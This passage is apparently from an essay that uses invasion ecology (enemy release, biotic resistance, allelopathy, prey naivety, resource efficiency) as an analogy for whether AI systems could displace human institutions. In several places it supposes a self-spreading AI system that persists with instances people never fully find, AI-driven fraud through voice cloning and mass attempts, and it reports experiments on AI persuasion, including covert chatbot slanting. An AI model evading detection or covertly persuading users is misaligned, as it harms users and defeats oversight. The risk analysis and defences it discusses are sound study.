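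One of the clearest results comes from soapbush, a tropical shrub that grows only in open places in its native Costa Rica but also invades forest in Hawaii. When researchers kept insects and fungi off the plants in both places, this improved growth and survival only in the Costa Rican forest. Enemies therefore seem to keep soapbush out of the forest in Costa Rica, and their absence seems to let it into the forest in Hawaii. Enemies made little difference on open ground in either place, so enemy release doesn't explain the shrub's success there.

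European beachgrass gave the opposite result. It has 33% fewer kinds of root-infecting fungus and 90% fewer kinds of harmful root worm in California than in the Netherlands, but in a similar experiment with soil organisms, it did not benefit from losing them. Torchin and Mitchell conclude that release in this stronger sense is common but not universal, though only a handful of such experiments existed when they wrote.

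The answer can also depend on which enemy the researchers remove. The experiment in *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* used tansy, a European plant that has invaded North America, and Canada goldenrod, a North American plant that has invaded Europe. Abroad, tansy escaped harm from insects but not from soil organisms, and its escape from insects depended on whether goldenrod was growing beside it. Goldenrod escaped harm from soil organisms but not from insects. A researcher who had tested only insects would have concluded that enemy release held for tansy but not for goldenrod.

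Generalist enemies complicate this further because they choose among several victims. *Strength of Enemy Release From Parasitoids Is Context Dependent* describes experiments on the African fig fly, a farm pest that has spread to the Americas, and a wasp whose young develop inside fly larvae and kill them. The wasp reduces the number of fig flies that reach adulthood, but it may do so less when larvae of a more suitable species are available, especially in crowded conditions. A newcomer may therefore be safe only while easier victims are around, and if it displaces them, the enemy may have only the newcomer left to attack.

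Even if introduced species were proven to lose less to natural enemies, that might not be why some become serious pests and most don't. Mitchell and Power found that plants that had escaped more of their pathogens were more widely listed as harmful, which is suggestive but only a correlation. The European green crab provides similar evidence. In its native range, crabs were smaller and less plentiful where more of them carried parasites that castrate their hosts. Introduced populations have none of these parasites, and their crabs grow larger.

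Other studies have looked for the same pattern and not found it. Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015), in *No release for the wicked*, planted 61 species outdoors and recorded damage for three years. Invasive species had escaped their enemies no more than other introduced species had. *Non native non naturalised plants suffer less herbivory*, a set of surveys across Europe, found that introduced plants that had not established in the wild suffered less leaf damage than natives, while those that had established suffered about as much. In the large outdoor experiment reported in *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities*, introduced plants took over even though plant-eating insects gathered on them and moved between them and the natives.

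Time may explain some of the conflict, since invaders gather new enemies over the decades. But these results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the species with the fewest enemies wins, and Colautti et al. (2004) had already argued against such a rule. There is good evidence that invaders usually carry fewer enemies than they did at home, mixed evidence that they suffer less from enemies than their new neighbours do, and weaker evidence still that this explains their success. For AI, enemy release is therefore a real possibility to check in each case, but not a general law that newcomers have an easier time.

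### How well do residents resist?

Local enemies also attack newcomers, and local competitors take resources from them. Ecologists call the combined effect biotic resistance. *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine et al., 2004) pooled experiments on competing plants, the diversity of the resident community, plant-eating animals and soil fungi as possible sources of this resistance. All except the fungi greatly reduced how well invaders established and performed. Plant-eating animals had as large an effect as competing plants, which is surprising if invaders generally succeed because nothing eats them.

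But the residents almost never kept an invader out altogether. Levine and colleagues concluded that they mostly limit how common an invader becomes once established. An earlier review, *When do herbivores affect plant invasion?*, similarly found that herbivores often reduced an introduced plant's growth, seed production and survival, but there was little evidence that they stopped it from spreading.

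Under Chesson's model, we would expect a newcomer to persist at a low level if enemies keep its fitness too low for displacement but high enough for establishment. An AI system could similarly persist at a low level for years, with people finding many of its instances but never all of them, and incumbents might be able to tolerate that.

The kind of enemy also matters. Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006), in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*, combined 63 field experiments on more than 100 introduced plant species. Native plant-eaters suppressed the introduced plants, while introduced plant-eaters made them more abundant and varied. Parker and colleagues think this is because plants are most vulnerable to generalist animals they have had no chance to adapt to, such as local deer for an introduced plant or imported cattle for a native one.

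This fits the results from the Californian cattle pasture. It also weakens the idea that being new is an advantage in itself, because a newcomer is unprepared for the enemies it meets, even if they may be equally unprepared for it. AI agents that have just begun to handle money, for instance, would enter an economy full of experienced fraudsters, who may find them easier to cheat than people are.

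Mitchell and Power found signs of both release and resistance in the same data. Among plants listed as agricultural weeds, those that had picked up more pathogens in the United States were a problem in fewer places. But local parasites don't always help the residents. Kelly et al. argue that "spillback", in which native parasites multiply in an introduced host and then infect more native animals, may be common. This is also apparent competition, with a parasite in place of the predator.

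Ecologists have more confidence in enemy release than in biotic resistance. Jeschke et al. (2012) reviewed six leading hypotheses about invasions and found that enemy release was among the better supported and biotic resistance among the worse. They also found that, for all six, later studies tended to be less favourable than early ones.

### Mirror bacteria

All these invaders belong to the same tree of life as their enemies, so something in the new place can usually eat or infect them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) that hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life might escape their enemies far more thoroughly. Nobody has made one, and the group thought that doing so was probably at least a decade away.

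Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life on Earth relies mainly on one of the two for each. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that infect bacteria and the microbes that digest them also depend on shape. All of these might fail against mirror bacteria, which would be built from the opposite forms, much as a left hand fails to fit a right glove. The group feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could persist in soil and water because few natural enemies could attack them.

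The mismatch would also handicap the bacteria, which would probably grow poorly on many nutrients because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. This is an extreme case of the invasion argument, with a low e and an h close to zero. The commenter in the "grey goo" discussion had imagined something similar a year earlier.

However, escaping enemies cannot save an organism that is too inefficient. Even without enemies, it needs a resource level of m / e to break even. In the worked example, the resource stood at 10 when no organism was using it. An organism with the ordinary loss rate of 0.2 and an e of 0.01 would need a level of 20, so it would die out even with no enemies. The group judged that mirror bacteria could find enough to live on in many places, but it inferred this from chemistry and laboratory biology. There is no field evidence, and the group advised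 against creating the organism to find out.

Experts have since disagreed, mainly about how urgent the danger is and how much research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still far beyond present abilities, and that fear of one should not stop work on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. His argument is compatible with the original warning about what such an organism would do.

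When a weed becomes invasive, ecologists can search its native range for an insect that eats it. A mirror bacterium or a self-spreading AI system would have no native range, so people would have to make its enemy themselves.

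## Unfamiliar attacks on unprepared incumbents

An invader that suffers as much from enemies as the residents do can still win if it harms the residents. An attack that kills residents raises their losses, and one that stunts them lowers their e. Either kind raises the residents' break-even level, R* = (m + h) / e. A novel weapon is a trait, such as a toxin, that harms residents because they have never encountered it before.

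Suppose an invader is three-quarters as efficient as the incumbent in the worked example and has the same loss rate. Its R* is 0.6 / 0.075 = 8, against the incumbent's 6, so it should fail. But if its weapon adds a little more than 0.2 to the incumbent's loss rate, the incumbent's R* rises above 8 and the invader wins. How much the weapon adds depends on how many invaders are nearby. One poisonous plant in a large field does almost nothing to the average resident, so a weapon is most useful to an invader that is already common in some patch, whereas enemy release helps even a lone arrival.

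### Knapweed and its neighbours

Diffuse knapweed is a serious weed in western North America but a minor plant across most of its native range in Europe and Asia. In the foothills of the Caucasus, it grows among grasses from many of the same genera that it outcompetes in America. If knapweed won in America by being better at getting water or nutrients, we would expect it to beat similar grasses at home too.

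For *Invasive plants versus their new and old neighbors*, Callaway and Aschehoug (2000) collected knapweed and grass seed in the Caucasus and grew the knapweed in sand, in competition with either the Caucasian grasses or related North American ones. In some treatments they mixed in activated carbon, which binds organic molecules and so removes much of what roots release. Callaway and Ridenour (2004) report in *Novel weapons* that the knapweed suppressed the American grasses about 70% more than the Caucasian ones. Carbon sharply reduced the harm to the American grasses but not to the Caucasian ones.

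The knapweed came from the same place in every comparison, so its efficiency can't explain why it harmed one set of grasses more than the other. Because the two sets were related, a difference in the type of grass is a less likely explanation. The results with carbon suggest that root chemicals caused harm. Still, grasses from two continents may differ in more than their past exposure to knapweed. The knapweed also reduced the American grasses' uptake of phosphorus, and carbon did not change this effect, so some of the harm may not come from a toxin that carbon removes.

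### The search for the toxin

Researchers soon proposed 8-hydroxyquinoline as diffuse knapweed's chemical weapon. In pots of field soil, the compound suppressed American species about 30% more than Caucasian ones. But *Phenolics and Plant Allelopathy*, a review of such chemicals, reports that a later search found none in soils from 12 field sites.

The bigger dispute concerned spotted knapweed, a close relative that by 2004 occupied over 7 million acres of the United States. Thirteen species of insect released to control it had failed, so a lack of insect enemies looked like a poor explanation for its spread. In 2003 Bais and colleagues reported in *Science* that the plant's roots release a toxin called catechin, and that European grasses tolerate it better than American ones do. They also reported high levels of catechin in the soil.

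Later measurements did not confirm those levels. Other chemists found that the published methods could not properly extract catechin, and with better methods they measured up to a hundred times less from plants grown in the laboratory. Perry, Thelen and colleagues, including Callaway, detected it in only 20 of 402 soil samples in *Concentrations of the allelochemical (±)-catechin in Centaurea maculosa soils*. A correction to the *Science* paper followed. *Soil Biota Reduce Allelopathic Effects of the Invasive Eupatorium adenophorum* summarises it as saying that nobody had been able to reproduce the high, consistent levels.

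Another 2003 paper, Weir, Bais and Vivanco's *Intraspecific and Interspecific Interactions Mediated by a Phytotoxin, (-)-Catechin*, was retracted in 2009 by two of its three authors. Catechin had turned up in laboratory blanks, which should have contained none, and some of the catechin the laboratory had bought contained the weedkiller 2,4-D. The retraction notice calls the results on toxicity and germination "meaningless".

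Catechin may still do some harm. *Phytotoxic Effects of (±)-Catechin In vitro, in Soil, and in the Field* reports damage to plants in all three settings. Perry and colleagues once found very high levels around every plant at a site, so the roots may release it in pulses. But *Understanding the Influence of Secondary Metabolites in Plant Invasion Strategies*, a 2024 review, still presents the early findings as compelling evidence despite the later corrections.

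The experiment from 2000 holds up better because it compared whole plants and didn't depend on identifying the right chemical. The catechin work identified a plausible weapon that could harm other plants in a dish, but it got the dose in the field wrong. A detailed account of how an AI system might overwhelm people could likewise describe a plausible mechanism but be wrong about how strong it would be in practice.

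Looking at many species at once helps guard against a single bad measurement. Singh and Daehler (2023), in *Meta-analytic evidence that allelopathy may increase the success and impact*, pooled experiments on chemical interference by grasses. They asked whether introduced grasses harm native plants more than native grasses do. They also asked whether native grasses harm newcomers more than they harm other natives, since newcomers have no history with the residents' chemicals either. They concluded that these chemicals may increase the success and impact of invasive grasses, though this finding concerns only one plant family.

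### Prey that don't know the predator

The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The island's birds had no experience of a tree-climbing snake that hunts at night, and within about 40 years the snake had wiped out most of the native forest bird species. Biologists call such victims naive prey because they fail to recognise or resist an unfamiliar attacker.

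Naivety was probably only part of the cause. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* attributes collapses of this kind both to prey's inability to avoid or fight off a new predator and to the very high densities that introduced predators often reach. On Guam the snakes could also eat lizards, so they didn't starve as the birds ran out, which is another case of apparent competition.

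Growers brought cane toads to Queensland, Australia, in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane. The toads carry a powerful poison in their skin, and Australia has no native toads, so quolls (cat-sized marsupials) and large lizards that attacked them often died. The toads did not have to outcompete these predators for food, because a predator's normal response to a slow, edible-looking animal was enough to kill the predator. An office whose software opens and acts on every incoming document might be exposed in a similar way.

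Prey can be naive to different degrees. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* describes a scheme by Banks and Dickman that starts with prey that don't recognise the enemy at all. For example, *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that bandicoots on an island are naive to dogs, while their mainland relatives, which have long lived with dingoes, avoid dogs.

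Other prey recognise the danger but respond in the wrong way. New Zealand's kakapo, a flightless parrot, freezes when alarmed, which works against an eagle hunting by sight but is useless against a cat that can smell it. Newcomers make such mistakes too. In *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, Papacostas and Freestone (2019) report that the recently introduced Asian shore crab responded ineffectively to one of its predators, while clams failed to recognise the crab.

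Prey can also respond correctly but too weakly. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* pooled 274 results on how snails, clams and other shellfish change when they detect a predator. On a standardised scale, the average response was 1.01 to native predators and 0.25 to introduced ones. The lower average could also come from a mix of species that respond fully and species that don't respond at all.

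### How fast naivety fades

Anton et al. (2020) combined studies from around the world and found that prey were naive to introduced predators in seas and fresh water but not on land. This naivety was strongest towards predators with no close native relatives. Anton et al. also estimated that prey need around 200 generations before they show defensive behaviour towards an introduced predator.

Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, dispute the figure of 200 generations. They gathered 134 experiments that compared how wary small mammals of 36 species were of a predator's scent and of a control scent. The average response was 0.6 on a standardised scale for both native and introduced predators. The response did not depend on how many generations the prey had lived with the introduced predator, or on how much that predator differed from native ones.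 The range of uncertainty for both averages was 0.3 to 0.9, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (2024) reports the same result for foxes.

Some animals quickly learn to be wary of new predators. Wallach and colleagues cite burrowing bettongs, small marsupials that became warier within 18 months of exposure to cats. Animals can also lose the ability to recognize predators. Quolls that spent 13 years on an island without cats or dingoes responded less to the scent of either. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* adds that prey have regained it within one generation of a predator's return.

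However, all of this evidence comes from survivors. Wallach and colleagues deliberately studied populations that had already lived through first contact, and they accept that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions, though nobody can now test this. Prey that are wary of a predator's scent may also still fail to escape the predator. The evidence fits a dangerous early period that ends quickly for populations that survive it. A large, widespread population can survive such a period, but a small one may die out before it learns.

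### What would be new to a human institution?

Banks, courts and offices have centuries of experience with liars and thieves, so a fraudster with a computer is in most respects a familiar predator. An AI system would have to do something unusual to count as a novel one. It might plausibly differ in its speed, in how many attempts it can make at once, or in its ability to imitate people the victim trusts.

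Many safeguards work partly because human attackers are slow. Suppose a trick succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who makes 20 calls a day would wait well over a year for a success, on average, while a system that makes a million attempts a day would succeed about a hundred times daily. The system wins without being more efficient per attempt than the person, as long as its attempts use few resources and nobody stops them.

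The three kinds of naivety apply fairly well to AI attacks. An employee who mistakes a cloned voice for the finance director's has failed to recognise the attacker. Staff who look for clumsy spelling are looking for the wrong sign if the forgery is fluent. A fraud team that correctly investigates 50 cases a day is responding too weakly if 5,000 arrive.

Finding out whether real institutions are this unprepared requires measuring their losses, not just listing tricks. Researchers have measured persuasion in the laboratory and in settings closer to real-world conditions.

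### Outtalking the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could change strangers' minds in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The strangers rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, and weren't told whether their partner was human. Compared with a non-political conversation, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 percentage points and the debaters moved it by about 8.

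The team then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters and limiting some AI systems to human writing speed and length. The coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
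| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

Restricting the AI removes the suspected weapon, as activated carbon did in the knapweed experiment, and the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappears. The unrestricted AI also persuades less efficiently per word than the debaters, since it uses over five times as many words per reply for less than twice the effect. This hardly limits the AI, because generating words takes little compute, although readers still have to take time to read them.

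Why the extra words work is less certain. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. The human and AI groups that made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were accurate. But the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data why more claims persuade. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

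The AI's advantage extended to raising money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI system or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments. Canvassers and advertisers are therefore incumbents that an AI system might displace in text-based campaigns.

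The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to fit into ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, another group had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

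The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. The estimated effects on support for a payment of $1,500 a month were 1 percentage point for the hidden campaign and 21 for the open conversation.

Limited exposure explains part of this. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Assignment to the hidden campaign raised the share of people who encountered its argument by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those people was 0.068, so limited reach roughly halved the overall effect, to 0.034. Even among the people reached, the effect was about a fifth of an open conversation's, probably in part because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect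 immediately. More exposure did not clearly increase the effect, since people whose earlier chats offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but moved no further.

Users also rated the hidden persuader as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company wanting a bigger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make it easier to catch.

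The two sets of results are consistent, because AI can out-argue people in a long conversation, but getting them into one is hard. The field experiment is the better guide to a chatbot company quietly slanting its product. It may understate what a determined company could do, because its chatbot had restrained instructions and no special training for persuasion. The experiment also covered only one issue, and a shift of one percentage point could still decide a close election.

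### Where familiar defences still apply

Several old obstacles to persuasion work even when people don't recognise an AI system. People ignore most political messages and forget most of what does persuade them. They can also stop using a product they distrust. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines a related risk to campaigns, that voters may regard AI outreach as illegitimate. Because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, auditors can ask it the same questions over time and look for a new slant. The results with restricted AI suggest that a forum could remove much of AI's measured advantage by limiting the length and speed of replies, though this would not limit how many conversations an AI system holds at once.

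Neither experiment tested impersonation of trusted people. The persuaders in the conversation experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An AI that impersonated a friend or manager might gain that advantage, so the weak result for hidden persuasion gives little reason to expect such fraud to fail.

Some defences work only if somebody notices the attack, while others work even if nobody does. A clerk who relies on recognising a caller's voice is naive prey for an attacker who can clone it. A rule that she must call back on a number already on file and get a second signature before sending money works just as well against a perfect imitation, provided that the attacker doesn't control the phone line or the second signatory.

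## Evidence that successful invaders are often more efficient

Many invaders use resources better than their neighbours, although an invader that has escaped its enemies or that poisons its neighbours can win without doing so. The Californian grasses may be unusual in not using resources better, but how unusual they look depends on where researchers grow the plants and what they count as efficiency.

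### Related plants in poor habitats

Native plants should be most likely to outperform invaders in efficiency where light, water or nutrients are scarce, because the natives there have had a long time to adapt to the shortage. Funk and Vitousek (2007) studied three such habitats in Hawaii, each short of one of these resources, and compared invasive plants with related natives. They measured how much carbon a leaf took from the air per unit of nitrogen it contained, water it lost or light it absorbed. The invaders were generally more efficient at the moment of measurement, but the two groups were about equal over the life of a leaf.

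These two results can both be true. Suppose two leaves contain the same amount of nitrogen, but one fixes 10 units of carbon a day for 100 days and the other fixes 5 a day for 200 days. The fast leaf is twice as efficient each day, but both fix 1,000 units over their lifetimes. If building each leaf takes 100 units of carbon, the fast leaf recovers that amount in 10 days and the slow one in 20. A plant with fast leaves can therefore put carbon into new growth sooner, which helps when there is open ground to fill, but it has to find new nitrogen twice as often, which is a disadvantage when nitrogen is hard to get.

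In *The physiology of invasive plants in low-resource environments*, Funk (2013) later counted the studies comparing invaders with other plants, mostly natives, where a resource was scarce.

| Scarce resource | Measure | Invader better | No difference | Other plant better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients | Nutrient-use efficiency | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Water | Water-use efficiency | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Light | Carbon fixed per unit of light absorbed | 3 | 7 | 1 |
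| Light | Cheapness of leaves, or carbon fixed per unit of energy spent on building them | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The other plants did better in only 3 of these 46 results. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and doesn't show how big the differences were. Most of the measures are also short-term, and short-term measures favoured the invaders in Hawaii. Still, no study on nutrient-poor soils found the invader less efficient. In an earlier study in Hawaii, *Leaf construction cost, nutrient concentration, and net CO2 assimilation*, Baruch and Goldstein (1999) found that invaders fixed 15% more carbon per unit of nitrogen than natives did.

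Invaders are sometimes more efficient over a leaf's whole lifetime too. *Functional traits and resource-use strategies of native and invasive plants* (Heberling 2015) compared 18 invasive and 14 native shrubs and vines from the forests of eastern North America, all grown in one garden. The invaders' leaves took more resources to build and contained more nitrogen, but they made up for this by fixing 20% more carbon a day and living 24 days longer. Their efficiency advantage was therefore greatest over the leaf's whole life, unlike in Hawaii.

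Heberling also measured two species on both sides of the Atlantic. Buckthorn, a European shrub that has invaded North America, photosynthesised 50% faster in New York State than in northern France. Black cherry, a North American tree that has invaded Europe, photosynthesised at about the same rate in both places. Photosynthesis therefore does little to explain black cherry's success in Europe, where its soil pathogens are less deadly. The plants were growing wild, so soil or climate might explain the difference in buckthorn.

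### Do invaders perform better in general?

Van Kleunen and colleagues (2010) pooled 117 studies comparing 125 invasive plant species with 196 non-invasive ones, most of them native to the study area. To combine traits measured in different units, they divided the difference between two species' averages by the variation among individual plants. The invaders scored higher in all six groups of traits: physiology, leaf area, allocation to shoots, growth rate, size and fitness.

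When the native species in a comparison was known to be invasive elsewhere, none of the six differences was statistically significant. This suggests that plants that succeed as invaders also perform well at home. However, the team found no significant difference between these comparisons and the rest, so the evidence for this is weak. Researchers may also prefer to study the most conspicuous invaders, which would exaggerate the average gap.

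Daehler's 2003 review found that, in 79 comparisons with natives growing in the same places, invaders were not significantly more likely to grow faster, compete better or produce more offspring. In 94% of the 55 comparisons that covered more than one growing condition, the native did at least as well as the invader on some important measures in some conditions, usually where resources were scarce or under a particular pattern of disturbance. Burns, Halpern and Winn (2007) cite the review as evidence that invaders often have an advantage only in favourable environments. They add that, across many kinds of plants, fast growth in good conditions tends to go with poor performance in harsh ones.

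The 94% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because a native needs only one good result to count toward it. Suppose an invader really is better on three measures in two conditions, and each of the six tests has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one misses the difference is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Many invaders that were better on every measure in every condition would still appear to be matched by a native in at least one test.

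Van Kleunen and colleagues checked whether the invaders' performance advantage shrank in harsher conditions, and found no significant change. But they defined the harsh environment in each study as the one where the plants did worst, which could mean shade or drought as easily as poor soil. Their result is strong evidence that invaders perform better on average, but it doesn't rule out Daehler's claim that natives do as well as invaders in particular places.

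*From the Ground Up* (Campbell, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 comparisons of invasive and native roots from 22 articles. No single root trait was associated with invasion everywhere. On rich, undisturbed soils, invaders had heavier roots in eight of nine comparisons. Only seven comparisons of any root trait came from poor, undisturbed soils, and those on nitrogen efficiency gave mixed results. This lack of data is unfortunate, because native plants that use nutrients sparingly should have their best chance on such soils.

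### Fast growth, thrift and competitive ability

Most of the traits in these reviews measure performance, and a plant can perform well without being efficient. It can grow quickly by taking in more of a resource or by getting more growth from each unit, and only the second makes it efficient. Competitive ability also depends on losses and on what the neighbours do.

Fast growth is easy to mistake for efficiency. According to *Resource-use efficiency explains grassy weed invasion in a low-resource savanna* (2015), an alien grass in northern Australia fixed carbon and lost water 30–40% faster than the native grass during the wet season. A plant that does both 35% faster grows faster, but fixes no more carbon per litre of water.

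Funk describes two more invaders that seem to succeed by taking up more resources. Cat's-ear, a relative of the dandelion that grows on poor volcanic soils, was no more efficient with nitrogen than a related native plant. The researchers proposed that it takes up more nitrogen and spreads it thinly over a larger leaf area. In the Mojave Desert, an invasive brome grass grows more root, takes up water faster and leaves the soil drier than its native neighbours do. Under Tilman's rule, leaving less water for other plants gives the brome an advantage, which it gains by using more water.

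Some invaders grow fast and also make good use of scarce resources. *High water-use efficiency and growth contribute to success of non-native Erodium cicutarium* (2014) reports that stork's-bill, a small annual that has invaded the Sonoran Desert, used water efficiently, grew quickly when water was plentiful and suffered less from competition than a native relative. Norway maple, a common invader of forests in the north-eastern United States, survives at 2% of full sunlight and also grows fast at 80%, although trees that are good at one are usually worse at the other.

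Being more efficient does not guarantee that an invader will outcompete a native. In *Invasive‐plant traits, native‐plant traits, and their divergences as invasion factors* (2024), Li, Yue and colleagues grew invaders and natives together in pairs, and several natives outcompeted all three invaders. *Inter‐ and Intraspecific Competition in Invasive Lactuca serriola* (2024) cites studies suggesting that invaders may compete better than rare natives but only about as well as common or weedy ones. Comparing an invader with rare natives could therefore make it look unusually competitive.

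Arrival order matters too. In California's Central Valley, exotic annuals badly suppress newly sown native grasses, but *Initial success of native grasses is contingent on multiple interactions* also describes established native cover as one of the most effective ways to keep the annuals from taking over.

### Why disturbance favours wasteful growers

Fire, ploughing and grazing kill plants and leave their light, water and nutrients unused. Fertiliser also creates a surplus of nutrients. The effect of a surplus on competition is easiest to see with two hypothetical plants, neither of which has special enemies or weapons.

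| | Thrifty native | Wasteful invader |
|---|---|---|
| Relative speed of uptake | 1 | 3 |
| Growth per unit taken up | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| e (uptake × growth per unit) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Loss rate | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| R* | 2 | 4 |
| Growth per head when R = 10 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Growth per head when R = 3 | 0.05 | −0.12 |

The invader builds tissue that takes little to make but soon dies, so its loss rate is high. If the system is left alone, the native draws the resource level, R, down to 2 and the invader dies out. But whenever R is above about 5.4, the invader grows faster than the native despite being less efficient.

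Suppose each fire kills the same share of both plants and raises R to 10 for five units of time, after which R falls to 3. During the surplus, the invader gains on the native at a rate of 0.32 per unit of time, which makes it about five times as plentiful relative to the native as it was before. Once R is 3, it loses ground at a rate of 0.17, so the native needs a little over nine units of time to recover its share. If fires come more often than about once every 14 units, the invader gains overall. (In reality R would fall gradually, and faster as the plants multiplied.)

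Experiments support this account, but the non-natives' advantage may depend on more than one resource increasing. *Increases in multiple resources promote competitive ability of naturalized non-native plants* (2022) describes experiments in China and Germany in which native and non-native plants grew about equally well when resources were low. Adding nutrients or light alone helped both groups about equally. The non-natives outgrew the natives only when both resources increased, perhaps because extra nitrogen is of little use to a plant that is short of light. Clearing vegetation often supplies both. Heberling felled trees and added nitrogen in a New York State forest, and the invaders there also responded more strongly than the natives, mainly to the extra light.

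Removing surplus resources should help the natives, and Funk cites many studies in which it did. For example, adding carbon to soil lowers the nitrogen available to plants, which often makes invaders less abundant. But this fails against an invader at least as efficient as the natives, because the shortage hurts the natives at least as much. For such species, Funk recommends direct removal, controlled burning or sowing natives similar to the invader.

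Very poor soils can keep fast growers out. Few invaders other than pines grow on Australian soils with less than 200 parts per million of phosphorus. Plants that do invade poor soils often have their own source of nutrients. Invasive legumes in Hawaii, for instance, get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria, and they have spread over young lava where no native plant got nitrogen this way.

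A business with plenty of investors' money is like ground after a fire. It can adopt a wasteful AI system because nobody else has a claim on the money yet. If the money runs short, a thriftier competitor should regain its advantage, unless the AI system has by then driven that competitor out or started earning its own income.

### The evolutionary imbalance hypothesis

In 2014, the ecologists Jason Fridley and Dov Sax proposed the evolutionary imbalance hypothesis, which holds that some invaders are better competitors because of where they evolved. Drawing on remarks by Darwin, they argued that natural selection has improved species more in some regions than in others with a similar climate. They expected the most improvement where populations are large and genetically varied, many lineages compete, and conditions have long been stable.

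In *On Superiority*, the science writer Carl Zimmer (2014) illustrates the idea with Connecticut, where many of the most abundant plants around his house, such as Japanese barberry, come from distant continents. Ice covered the area 20,000 years ago, and plants returned only after it thinned. East Asia has a similar climate, but its plants had a longer uninterrupted period in which to improve. The hypothesis predicts a lopsided exchange of species, and Heberling, whose doctoral adviser was Fridley, notes that many more species have invaded the forests of eastern North America from East Asia than have invaded East Asia from those forests.

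Counting invaders is a weak test, however, because introduced species that died out often leave no record. If gardeners imported more shrubs from East Asia than they exported there, the exchange would be lopsided even if the plants were equally good. *Plants That Evolved Under High Phylogenetic Diversity Have Higher Invasion Success* (Brian, van Kleunen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using experiments in which researchers sowed the seed themselves. The experiments covered 166 species, 64 of them native, in grassland plots in central Europe. The researchers tilled the soil in half the plots before sowing.

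The team scored each species by the plant diversity of its home regions, measured as the total branch length of those plants' evolutionary tree and adjusted for region size. Species from more diverse regions were more likely to survive the first year. They did equally well in tilled and untilled plots, whereas species from less diverse regions did worse without tilling. The same pattern held for native and non-native species, so being new to the place did not cause it.

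The advantage was hard to detect after that. The diversity of a species' home region had no measurable effect on how many of its plants survived the second year. In the experiment with detailed records of the residents, the only sown species that survived the second year in untilled plots came from more diverse regions than the residents did, but few plants were left by then. The team found no evidence that the newcomers displaced anything, but it could hardly have detected displacement because it surveyed the resident plants only once.

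David Tilman raised a related objection when Fridley and Sax published their idea. Zimmer (2014) reports in a *New York Times* column that Tilman welcomed the work but pointed out that an invading competitor rarely wipes out a native species. The two usually coexist, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. Chesson's theory offers one possible explanation, which is that a better competitor can coexist with a rival whose needs differ enough from its own.

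Fridley and Sax call these species "superior", meaning that they leave more offspring under identical conditions, which is a broader property than efficiency. Brian and colleagues found that species from diverse regions tended to have heavier seeds and leaves richer in nitrogen, but a few measured traits did not account for all of their advantage. Heavy seeds help a seedling survive in a crowd and nitrogen-rich leaves suit fast growth, but a plant can do either without using resources efficiently.

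This explanation for invasion is the closest to the second species argument about AI, because in both the newcomer wins by being better. If it applies to an AI system, restoring the defences the system escaped may not be enough to stop it.

### How much of the first step survives

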